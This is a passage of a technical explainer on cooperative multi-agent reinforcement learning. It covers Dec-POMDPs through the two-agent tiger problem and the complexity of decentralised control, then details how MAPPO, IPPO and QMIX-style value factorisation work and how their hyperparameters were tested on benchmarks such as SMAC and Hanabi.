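# Multi-agent PPO and QMIX as baselines in cooperative reinforcement learning, and how their failures under partial observability are explained

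## Cooperative reinforcement learning when no agent sees the whole state

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act as a team. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as the controller of one robot in a group or of one soldier in a simulated battle. All the agents receive the same reward, and in many tasks each sees only part of the situation. Researchers usually compare new algorithms with two older ones, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) and QMIX. Both sometimes fail when agents see little of the situation, and researchers disagree about why.

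### From one agent to a team

At every moment the environment is in some state, a full description of everything that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward for that step. A run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities of actions. Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected return.

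The algorithms rely mainly on two further quantities. The value function $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under a given policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows the Q-function of the best policy can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value. It also needs no memory of the past, because the next state depends only on the current state and action.

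That convenience disappears when the agent receives only an observation, a partial and perhaps noisy signal of the state. The standard model of a team in this position is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues devised a small example of this model. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent can open either door or listen, and neither observes what the other does or hears.

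Amato (2026) writes the Dec-POMDP as a tuple in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The tuple's parts, in lightly adapted notation, correspond to the tiger problem as follows.

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | number of agents | 2 |
| $S$, $b_0$ | states and starting probabilities | tiger left or tiger right, 0.5 each |
| $A_i$ | actions of agent $i$; a joint action has one per agent | open left, open right, listen |
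| $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ | probability of the next state given the joint action | the tiger stays put while both listen; opening any door places it afresh at random |
| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | one reward for the whole team | see below |
| $\Omega_i$ | observations of agent $i$ | noise on the left, noise on the right |
| $O(\mathbf{o} \mid \mathbf{a}, s')$ | probability of the joint observation | if both listen, each hears the correct side with probability 0.85, independently; otherwise the noise is a coin toss |
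| $H$, $\gamma$ | number of steps (horizon) and discount factor | a fixed number of steps, no discount |

The rewards favour acting together. If both agents open the treasure door, the team earns 20, and if both open the tiger's door, it loses 50. If they open different doors, it loses 100. If one agent opens a door while the other listens, the team earns 9 for the treasure door and loses 101 for the tiger's. If both listen, it loses 2.

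A solution is a joint policy that maximizes expected return, made up of one policy $\pi_i$ per agent. Each $\pi_i$ may use only agent $i$'s own history $h_i$, which is everything that agent has observed and done so far in the episode.

### Why an agent needs its history, and its teammates' too

Suppose both agents have listened twice. An agent that heard the tiger on the left both times can put the probability of "tiger left" at 0.97. If it heard right and then left, the probability is back at 0.5. The latest observation is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only that observation must treat them alike, even though opening the right door is probably safe in the first case and has an even chance of revealing the tiger in the second.

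A single agent can replace its history with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, updated after every step. The belief keeps all the information in the history that matters for the future. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, explain why this fails for a team. A belief based on everyone's information requires every agent's actions and observations, and no agent has all of these during execution.

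In the tiger problem, the figure of 0.97 holds only if the teammate just listened. If the teammate opened a door on the second step, the tiger's position was reset at random and the second noise carried no information, so after two noises on the left the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent cannot tell that this happened, because it observes neither the teammate's action nor the reward. To interpret its own observations, it has to estimate what its teammate did, and the teammate acted on a history that the agent never saw.

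The teammate's history also matters when the agent chooses an action. If an agent believes "tiger left" with probability 0.85, and the teammate's next action does not depend on where the tiger is, then the rewards of Nair and colleagues give the following expected team reward for the next step.

| The teammate will | Agent opens right | Agent listens | Agent opens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| open right | +9.5 | −7.5 | −100 |
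| listen | −7.5 | −2 | −84.5 |
| open left | −100 | −84.5 | −39.5 |

The belief about the tiger is the same in every row, but the best reply changes each time. If the teammate is going to open the left door, the agent does best to open it too, even though it thinks the tiger is there. A more realistic teammate opens the door opposite the noise it heard. After one round of listening, there is a 0.255 probability that the two agents have heard the noise on different sides and so open different doors. With this teammate, opening the right door has an expected reward of about −12, even though the agent is 85 per cent sure that the treasure is there.

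The agent therefore needs a belief over pairs, each consisting of a state and the teammates' observation histories. Nair and colleagues show that if the teammates' policies are fixed, this belief turns the agent's task into an ordinary single-agent problem with partial observation. But the number of pairs can be very large. With two possible observations per step, one teammate has 1,024 possible observation histories after ten steps, and the agent must pair each of them with each state.

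An agent reasoning about its teammate must also account for the teammate's reasoning about it, and so on without end. The Dec-POMDP avoids this regress by choosing all policies together beforehand, so each agent knows how its teammates respond to what they see, but not what they have seen. Learning algorithms seldom compute beliefs about what teammates have seen explicitly. They commonly feed an agent's observations one by one into a recurrent neural network, whose internal state serves as a learned summary of that agent's history.

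### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The simplest exact method would list every joint policy and keep the best. In the tiger problem, two agents have 729 deterministic joint policies for two steps, about 4.8 million for three and roughly $2 \times 10^{14}$ for four. In general, the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because it is exponential in the number of histories, which is itself exponential in the number of steps.

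Better methods improve results on many tasks, but there is a limit to what they can do across all tasks. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected return reaches a given threshold. They proved that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of problems that an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly can solve in exponential time. "Complete" means that the problem is in NEXP and every other problem in NEXP can be converted efficiently into it.

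The corresponding question is easier for a single agent. It is complete for P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) if the agent sees the state, and for PSPACE (the problems solvable with polynomial memory) if it sees only observations. Since P and NEXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP. If NEXP is also larger than exponential time, as most theorists believe, the worst cases take longer than exponential time. Without a limit on the horizon, the problem for Dec-POMDPs is undecidable.

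The hardness proof by Bernstein and colleagues starts from the puzzle of whether square tiles of given types can cover a board of $n$ by $n$ squares, under rules about which types may be neighbours. Writing down $n$ takes only a few digits, so the board can be exponentially larger than its description. The proof turns this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment draws two squares at random and reveals one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square, and the team loses reward if the two answers could not belong to one valid covering. The task is hard because neither agent knows which square the other received, and that information matters to its own choice. The agents can avoid every penalty only if both answer from the same valid covering of the entire board.

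Papers that cite the NEXP-completeness theorem to motivate a new method sometimes overstate what it implies for a particular benchmark. The theorem alone does not explain why an algorithm scores badly on a particular map, because it concerns the hardest members of an infinite family of tasks, whereas a benchmark contains a few members that somebody picked. It also concerns optimal policies, while a good benchmark score requires only a good policy. (Guaranteeing a near-optimal policy is no easier in the worst case, but experiments with neural networks offer no such guarantee.) In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identified classes of decentralised problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, for instance by studying agents whose transitions and observations are independent of one another. At the easy extreme, if the starting state is fixed and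 nothing in the environment is random, some optimal joint policy ignores observations and plays a fixed sequence of actions.

### Training together, acting apart

Agents that must each act on their own history can learn from more than that history. Developers often train them in a simulator, where a program can read the true state and every agent's observations. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use anything the simulator offers, but each finished policy takes only its own agent's history as input. The true state is the main example of privileged information, which is available in training but not when the agents act. Amato traces centralised training with decentralised execution to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has defined it formally. He calls any information or coordination in training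 centralised if it is unavailable in execution.

Treating the whole team as a single agent with a joint history and a joint action requires constant communication during execution. It also scales badly, since five agents with ten actions each already have 100,000 joint actions. This growth makes a Q-function over joint actions hard to learn for large teams. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that even a perfect joint Q-function gives no obvious way to split the best joint action into choices that each agent can make alone. Two families of methods get around this difficulty.

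Policy-gradient methods with a central critic give each agent its own policy $\pi_i$ and adjust the policy's parameters $\psi_i$ directly. A second network, the critic, estimates the expected return. In its simplest form the update after one step is

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})\big]\,\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The bracket is positive when things went better than the critic predicted, and the update then makes the chosen action more likely in that history. The critic appears only inside the bracket and plays no part in execution, so it can take central information as input without giving the agents anything they will later lack. MAPPO belongs to this family.

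Value factorisation has no separate policy network. Each agent $i$ has a utility $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which scores each of its actions given its own history. During training, a formula or a network combines the utilities of the chosen actions into one team value, which the algorithm fits to the observed rewards. After training, each agent takes the action with its highest utility, so the combination must ensure that the individually best actions together form the best joint action under the team value. The earliest deep method of this kind adds the utilities, while QMIX, by Rashid and colleagues, allows a wider class of combinations. A utility only has to rank an agent's actions usefully and, despite the letter Q, does not estimate any particular return.

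### Independent learning and the moving target

The reference point for both families is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own history and the shared reward, as if it were alone. Independent Q-learning applies the standard update

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i',b)\big]$$

after every step, where $h_i'$ is the history extended by the latest action and observation, and $b$ runs over the actions open to the agent next. On the policy-gradient side the counterpart is independent PPO (IPPO), whose critic sees only what the agent itself sees. The label is a little generous, because the usual implementations of IPPO train one network on the data of all agents, and Amato points out that this is already a form of central training. If everything else is the same, MAPPO and IPPO differ only in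 the critic's input, so a comparison between them measures what the central information contributes.

An independent learner treats its teammates as part of the environment. The hidden state it faces is the true state plus the teammates' histories, the same pairs that appeared in the tiger problem. If the teammates' policies were fixed, this would be a well-defined single-agent task, and the learner could find its best response. But single-agent algorithms typically assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same transition probabilities and expected reward. That assumption fails here because the teammates are learning too.

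In the tiger problem, the value of an action changes sharply as a teammate learns. Early in training, the teammate picks among its three actions at random. An agent that listens on the first step and hears a noise on the left can then put the probability of "tiger left" at only about 0.62, because the teammate may have opened a door in the meantime. If the agent opens the right-hand door next, it should expect a team reward of about −47 for that step. Once the teammate has learned to listen on both steps, the expected reward for the same action after the same noise is −7.5. Data from early episodes now give the wrong value even though the environment is unchanged, a problem called non-stationarity. It makes stored experience unreliable, and for independent Q-learning it remains an open question which assumptions guarantee convergence, and to what. According to Amato, independent policy-gradient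 methods do reach a local optimum under mild assumptions, provided that all agents learn at the same time from the same episodes. A Q-function over joint actions avoids non-stationarity by taking the teammates' actions as an input, but it has the scaling problem described above.

Independent learning is simple and still often a strong competitor in practice. If a centralized method cannot beat it, the results do not show that the central information is useful.

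### The benchmarks

Most comparisons of these methods use a small set of simulated tasks, some of which barely test partial observability. The best known is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues proposed together with the journal version of QMIX. Each agent controls one unit in a small battle from the video game StarCraft II, sees only a limited area around it, and fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. Its successor, *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022), draws the team's composition and starting positions at random for every episode. SMAX imitates these battles in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing on graphics processors, and does not need the StarCraft II engine.

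In the multi-agent particle environments (MPE), simple particles move on a plane and solve small positioning and communication problems. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own and must convey hints through play. Google Research Football is a simulated football match with complex, random dynamics, and Ellis and colleagues note that it assumes a fully observable state. In Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen and must prepare and deliver dishes without blocking each other, usually with the whole kitchen in view. In MaBrax, several agents each control some of the joints of a simulated robot.

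## How multi-agent PPO works

MAPPO applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a single-agent algorithm, to a team. A plain policy-gradient method takes one step on a batch of data and then collects a new batch, because the old data came from the policy before the update. Taking further steps on the same batch often damages the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made several steps per batch workable by removing the incentive to move the policy far from the one that collected the data.

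Today's multi-agent PPO baseline goes back to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* by Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021). They did not propose a new algorithm, and the name MAPPO was already in use in 2020. At the time, most work on cooperative agents used off-policy methods, which store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, and PPO was thought to need too much data. Yu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully on MPE, SMAC, Hanabi and Google Research Football. On most tasks, it matched or outperformed off-policy methods, including QMIX, with a comparable amount of data. In 2026, Amato still calls some form of MAPPO the most widely used method with a central critic.

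### Collecting a batch

Training alternates between collecting data with the current policies and updating two neural networks, the actor (the policy) and the critic. In the recurrent version, both networks carry a vector of numbers from one time step to the next as a memory. At each step of an episode:

1. Each agent feeds its new observation and its memory vector into the actor, which outputs a probability for every action.
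2. The agent draws an action from these probabilities.
3. The critic, with a memory vector of its own, takes central information as input and outputs an estimate of the return from this point on.
4. The environment carries out the joint action and returns the shared reward and the next observations. The program stores all of this, including the memory vectors.

On SMAC, Yu and colleagues ran eight copies of the game in parallel for 400 steps each, for a total of 3,200 steps per batch. Every agent contributes one sample per step, so a team of five produces 16,000 samples per batch. A run of ten million steps has about 3,100 batches.

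Before the update, the program cuts the recorded sequences into chunks of ten steps and starts each chunk from the stored memory vector. Under partial observability, agents may need to remember what they observed earlier. The vector can carry this information for longer than ten steps, but gradients do not flow back past the start of a chunk, so the update cannot directly reinforce storing something that becomes useful only in a later chunk.

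On two of SMAC's hardest maps, 6h_vs_8z and corridor, Yu and colleagues settled on a policy without memory, a feed-forward network that receives only the current observation.

### Estimating advantages

The program next computes an advantage for every sample, which estimates how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average behaviour from the same point. The simplest estimate is the bracket from the policy-gradient update given earlier, also known as the temporal-difference error:

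$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the team reward at step $t$ and $x_t$ whatever the critic takes as input. This estimate uses one real reward and relies on the critic for everything afterwards. Waiting $k$ steps before relying on the critic gives

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{j}\, r_{t+j}\Big] - V(x_t) + \gamma^k V(x_{t+k}).$$

The same quantity equals $\delta_t + \gamma\delta_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}\delta_{t+k-1}$, because the intermediate values cancel. A larger $k$ makes the estimate less sensitive to the critic's errors but noisier, since more random events affect the sum of rewards.

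Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and named, averages over all $k$ and gives the $k$-step estimate the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. The average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the sum runs to the end of the recorded data.

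Suppose an undiscounted episode lasts three steps and gives a reward of 1 only at the last step. The critic's estimates before the three steps are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so the three errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. For the first action, $\lambda = 0$ gives an advantage of 0.1, which is the rise in the critic's estimate one step later. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is 0.5, the actual return minus the critic's first estimate. Yu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, which gives 0.47. They also set $\gamma = 0.99$, so in their setup an error eleven steps ahead is weighted about half as much as an immediate one.

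All agents receive the same reward, so their advantages at a given step can differ only if the critic's input differs between agents. If the input is the same for all of them, a soldier that fires at the right enemy gets the same advantage as one that wanders off at that moment. The difference between the two actions shows up only over many episodes, because wandering off coincides with bad outcomes more often than good shooting does.

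### The clipped policy objective

The actor's parameters $\psi$ change so as to increase

$$L(\psi)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\min\!\big(\rho_{t,i}\,\hat A_{t,i},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{t,i},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{t,i}\big)+\sigma\, S\big(\pi_\psi(\cdot\mid h_{t,i})\big)\Big],$$

$$\rho_{t,i}=\frac{\pi_\psi(a_{t,i}\mid h_{t,i})}{\pi_{\psi_{\text{old}}}(a_{t,i}\mid h_{t,i})}.$$

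Here $B$ is the number of time steps in the batch, $n$ is the number of agents, and $h_{t,i}$, $a_{t,i}$ and $\hat A_{t,i}$ are agent $i$'s history, action and advantage at step $t$. Yu and colleagues write the current observation in place of the history, but a recurrent actor's output depends on the whole history. The batch was collected with parameters $\psi_{\text{old}}$, so the probability ratio $\rho$ is 1 before the first update and 1.3 once the action has become 30 per cent more likely. The function $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces a ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearer endpoint.

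The last term is an entropy bonus. The entropy $S = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$ is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and largest for one that picks all actions equally often, so the bonus keeps the agents exploring for longer. Its weight $\sigma$ is small, for example 0.015 in two-player Hanabi.

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping works out as follows for a good action (advantage $+2$) and a bad one (advantage $-2$).

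| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped product | Clipped product | The objective counts | The next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | leaves this action alone |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | makes the action less likely |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | makes the action more likely |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | leaves this action alone |

In the first row, the good action is already 30 per cent more likely than before. The objective uses 2.4 instead of 2.6, and would still use 2.4 if the ratio rose to 1.5, so this sample stops contributing to the gradient. In the second row, a bad action has become more likely. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty of −2.6, so the gradient pushes the probability back down. If the objective used −2.4, it would be flat here too, and the sample could no longer help to correct the mistake.

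The rule is thus deliberately pessimistic. It limits how much a change that looks like an improvement can raise the objective, but counts the full effect of a change that looks harmful. A bad action can become more likely because one network computes the policy for all histories, so a step that raises an action's probability in one history may also raise it in another. For the same reason, a ratio can drift past the limit. Clipping removes the incentive to push it further but doesn't prevent it from moving.

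On the first gradient step, every probability ratio is 1, so the update is an ordinary policy-gradient step. Clipping takes effect only in later steps on the same batch.

### Updating the critic and discarding the data

The critic's parameters $\phi$ change so as to reduce

$$L(\phi)=\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\!\Big[\big(V_\phi(x_{t,i})-\hat R_t\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\phi(x_{t,i}),\,V_{\text{old}}(x_{t,i})-\varepsilon,\,V_{\text{old}}(x_{t,i})+\varepsilon)-\hat R_t\big)^2\Big],$$

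where $x_{t,i}$ is the critic's input for agent $i$, $\hat R_t$ the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, and $V_{\text{old}}$ the estimate from before the update. Suppose the old estimate was 0.5, the target is 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. If the new estimate is 1.0, its squared error is 0.25, but the clipped estimate of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.64. The loss takes the larger number, which does not fall if the estimate moves still closer to the target, so the critic stops there until the next batch. If the estimate has moved the wrong way, to 0.0, the loss is the full 2.25 and pulls it back.

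This term is easy to implement incorrectly. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) print it with a minimum where Yu and colleagues have a maximum. In the example, the minimum would let the estimate keep moving towards the target and would not correct a move in the wrong direction. This may be a misprint, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe the term as a restriction on the critic's update. In their settings, Yu and colleagues also replace the squared error with a Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors.

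An epoch is one pass over the whole batch, and the program may split the batch into mini-batches and take a gradient step on each. With ten epochs and no splitting, the program updates both networks ten times per batch. It then discards the batch and collects the next one with the updated actor.

### One network for all agents

The formulas above contain a single $\psi$ and $\phi$ because all agents share one actor and one critic in most MAPPO implementations. With this parameter sharing, every agent's experience trains the same networks, so in a team of ten, each network gets ten times as much data as it would if every agent had its own networks.

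Yu and colleagues compared shared and separate networks on ten SMAC maps. On the easy map 2s3z the choice hardly mattered, with median win rates of 100 per cent for shared networks and 99.1 for separate ones. On harder maps shared networks did far better, with rates of 89.1 against 44.4 per cent on 5m_vs_6m (five marines against six), 88.3 against 11.4 on 6h_vs_8z, and 90.6 against 13.0 on MMM2. They trained separate networks for the MPE task Comm, the only task where the agents had different observations and actions.

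Sharing a policy has a drawback when agents need different roles. Suppose two agents have identical histories and the team succeeds only if one goes left and the other right. A shared policy gives both the same probability $p$ of going left, so they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. The usual remedy is to add a unique agent identifier to the network's input. The same network can then send agent 1 left and agent 2 right every time.

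Identifiers also matter for dead units. When a SMAC unit dies, its own observation becomes all zeros apart from its identifier, while the central state still describes the battle. Agents are dead in only about 20 per cent of time steps on most maps, so the critic has few such inputs to learn from. Yu and colleagues replaced the critic's input for a dead agent with zeros plus the identifier, a technique called death masking. It clearly outperformed both keeping the central state and dropping the samples after death, and it lowered the critic's error on most maps. Zeros without the identifier did worse on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where agents may play different roles.

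### What separates MAPPO from IPPO

IPPO keeps the clipped losses, the advantage formula and usually the shared parameters. It changes only the critic's input, which is limited to the agent's own observations.

The earliest comparison strongly favoured IPPO. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, who introduced it in 2020, reported a median win rate of 80 per cent on corridor and 60 per cent on 6h_vs_8z. They took the MAPPO figures, 0 and 9 per cent, from another group's concurrent work. They suggested that the full state can make a critic worse because it is large and partly irrelevant. But Yu and colleagues later measured win rates of 98 to 100 per cent on corridor and 84 to 88 per cent on 6h_vs_8z for both methods. The 2020 gap therefore cannot be a general effect of giving the critic central information, and must have come from the particular input or other implementation details.

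In the 2021 results, MAPPO and IPPO perform similarly on nearly all SMAC maps. The largest difference is on 27m_vs_30m, where MAPPO won 86 or 94 per cent of battles, depending on the critic's input, and IPPO won 70. The pattern is clearer in Hanabi, where IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89 with two players, but 20.75 and 23.04 with five. MAPPO's critic in this game also receives the agent's own cards, which the agent cannot see. In Google Research Football the two methods are the same, because nothing is hidden from the agents.

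### What the critic receives

Yu and colleagues tested four versions of "central information" on SMAC, the only one of their benchmarks where more than one is available.

| Critic input | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenated observations | the local observations of all agents, end to end | ineffective, especially with many agents |
| Environment state | the simulator's own summary, the same for every agent | better, but weak on the harder maps |
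| Agent-specific state | the environment state plus the agent's own observation | strong |
| Pruned agent-specific state | the same without the features that appear twice | strong, and ahead of the unpruned version on several maps |

Concatenating the agents' observations makes the critic's input grow with the number of agents, and still leaves out anything that no agent observes. SMAC's environment state includes the health, shields and position of all units, but not which agent the value estimate is for, which moves and attacks are open to that agent, or how far away its enemies are. Yu and colleagues conclude that input size, agent-specific features and global information all matter. They recommend giving the critic both local and global features and checking that these do not make the input unnecessarily large.

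The advantage of pruning is small compared with the spread between runs. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the pruned input reached a median of 84.4 per cent and the unpruned one 63.3, with standard deviations of 34 and 19 points over six runs. Pruning also requires knowing which features overlap.

When the agent-specific state replaces the environment state, the critic's input identifies the agent being evaluated and includes the observation on which that agent acts, and the agents no longer all receive the same advantage. Without the observation, a critic given only the state can be biased under partial observability. The experiment shows that these changes help in combination, but it does not separate their effects.

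The critic's input also differs between benchmarks within the same study. MPE provides no global state, so MAPPO's critic there received the agents' concatenated observations, an input that performed very badly on SMAC.

### Normalisation, epochs, clip size and batch size

Four further settings had a marked effect on MAPPO's results.

Value normalisation rescales the critic's targets. Returns can change by orders of magnitude as policies improve, which makes them hard for a network to fit. Yu and colleagues kept a running mean and standard deviation of the returns, trained the critic on the standardised values, and converted its output back to the original scale when computing advantages. In the MPE task Spread, where returns range from below −200 to 0, good performance depended on normalisation. On several SMAC maps, it raised the final win rate or reduced variation between runs, and it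 never hurt performance.

The number of epochs and mini-batches determines how many gradient updates the algorithm makes on each batch. In single-agent control, tens of epochs and 32 or 64 mini-batches are common. On SMAC, 5 or 10 epochs worked well, but 15 consistently led to worse policies on the maps selected for this test, especially MMM2 and corridor. Splitting the batch hurt performance even more. With four mini-batches, MAPPO failed to solve any of the selected maps, and leaving the batch whole was best on 22 of 23 maps. On the two simplest MPE tasks, every setting reached the same final result, and 15 epochs got there sooner, but on Spread, fewer epochs and an unsplit batch were best. The resulting advice is to use at most 10 epochs on difficult tasks and 15 on easy ones, and to avoid mini-batches.

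In tests by Yu and colleagues, a clip size $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final win rates and less variation between runs. Values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 often led to lower final win rates. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend staying below 0.2, though their own tuned settings use exactly 0.2 on 19 of the 22 SMAC maps they list. The same $\varepsilon$ also limits the critic, so these tests cannot separate the effects of policy and value clipping.

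In nearly all cases, final performance was poor when the batch size was below a certain threshold. Larger batches beyond that threshold often brought no further gain, and sometimes the agents needed more game steps to reach a given win rate. The right size varies widely, and the main experiments used 3,200 steps per batch on SMAC and 100,000 in Hanabi.

### Does reusing data hurt because teammates change?

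Yu and colleagues found that training for more epochs on the same batch lowered performance on hard tasks. They conjecture that each extra epoch lets every agent's policy move further, so the environment changes more between batches from any one agent's point of view. If so, few epochs and a small clip both help by slowing the non-stationarity described in the previous section.

The mechanism is plausible, and arithmetic suggests that its effect could be strong. PPO clips each agent's ratio separately, but the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. With a clip size of 0.2, if each agent makes its action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 2.5 times as likely with five agents and about 137 times as likely with 27. With a clip size of 0.05, these factors are about 1.3 and 3.7.

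However, reusing data too often also does harm when there are no teammates. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues trained single agents on seven simulated robot tasks and scored them on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO with a clip size of 0.2 scored 0.82, and the same method without any limit on policy changes scored −0.39. The advantages in a batch are estimated for the policy that collected it, so they become less accurate as the learner's policy changes. Repeated steps can also overfit to noise in a finite sample. Either effect could explain why 15 epochs do worse than 5 on a hard SMAC map. Mini-batches complicate the explanation, because splitting a batch in four quadruples the number of steps and bases each step on a quarter of the data. Yu and colleagues explain the effect of mini-batches differently, suggesting that gradients estimated from more data are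 more accurate.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had made a similar conjecture about IPPO and tested one alternative, that clipping helps only by slowing learning down. IPPO without clipping of either kind did poorly on all six maps they studied, and a lower learning rate did not provide the same benefit as clipping. This makes the alternative unlikely but does not rule out the explanations from single-agent learning.

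Neither study froze the teammates' policies, which would directly test whether changing teammates explain why more epochs hurt performance. Such a test would train one agent with 5 and with 15 epochs per batch while the others stay fixed, then compare the drop in performance at 15 epochs with the drop when all agents learn. If the drop is just as large with fixed teammates, changing teammates are not the cause.

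### What current libraries run under the name MAPPO

Many researchers no longer use the code that Yu and colleagues released. Three widely known alternatives build on single-agent implementations of PPO. In *JaxMARL* (2023), MAPPO and IPPO derive from PureJaxRL. They share parameters across agents of the same kind and come with feed-forward or recurrent policies. InstaDeep's *Mava* also started from PureJaxRL, but it has separate programs for the feed-forward and recurrent versions of each method, so users decide whether agents have memory when they choose which file to run. *BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) reuses the PPO implementation from the TorchRL library. It makes parameter sharing optional for both actor and critic, and its central critic can take either a global state or the concatenated observations.

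This history matters because Yu and colleagues partly blamed PPO's weak reputation in multi-agent work on settings carried over from single-agent practice. Mava and BenchMARL keep their numerical defaults in configuration files that users can override, and both also publish tuned results. InstaDeep tuned each algorithm for 40 trials before benchmarking it. BenchMARL shares hyperparameters across the experiments of a benchmark where possible, whereas Yu and colleagues chose the number of epochs, clip size and network type separately for each map.

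Other published defaults differ from the 2021 recommendations. CleanMARL's documentation page, *Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, lists 3 epochs, a clip size of 0.2, $\lambda = 0.95$ and an entropy weight of 0.001. Agent identifiers are on by default, but return normalisation is off. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defaults to a feed-forward network without parameter sharing. On MMM2, using separate networks alone lowered Yu and colleagues' result by more than 77 percentage points.

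## How QMIX works

QMIX applies Q-learning to the value of a whole team. Each update moves the team value of a recorded step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, so the algorithm has to find that joint action for each update.

In a large team, an exhaustive search for the best joint action is impossible. On the SMAC map 27m_vs_30m, each of 27 marines has 36 actions: four moves, stopping, a null action for dead units, and an attack on each of 30 enemies. The team therefore has about $10^{42}$ joint actions. Even if a search found the best one, each marine would still need a way to choose its own part of it alone.

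### Adding up utilities

The simplest way out is to build the team value as a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, gave each agent a utility that depends only on its own history and action, and defined

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i,a_i),$$

where $\mathbf h$ is the joint history and $\mathbf a$ the joint action. Each agent's action affects only one term, so the sum is largest when every agent maximises its own term. On 27m_vs_30m, 27 searches over 36 actions replace one search over $10^{42}$. After training, each marine carries out its own search and needs nothing from the others.

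The method, known as VDN, learns from only the team's reward. It fits the sum of the agents' utilities to that reward and uses the error to update all the utilities at once. If the team earns 2 more whenever agent 1 fires, whatever agent 2 does, then over many samples only agent 1's utility for firing can account for the difference. Sunehag and colleagues wanted to separate the agents' contributions in this way because of what they call the lazy agent problem. One agent learns something useful, and its teammate then learns to do very little, because the teammate's exploration would disturb the first agent and lower the shared reward.

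The split into utilities is not unique. Adding 5 to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracting 5 from all of agent 2's leaves the sum and both agents' choices unchanged. So a utility on its own does not estimate any return.

A sum is exact when the agents' contributions are independent, but only approximate when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Amato's earlier tutorial, *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that even a poor approximation may rank the best actions first.

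### When individual choices agree with the team value

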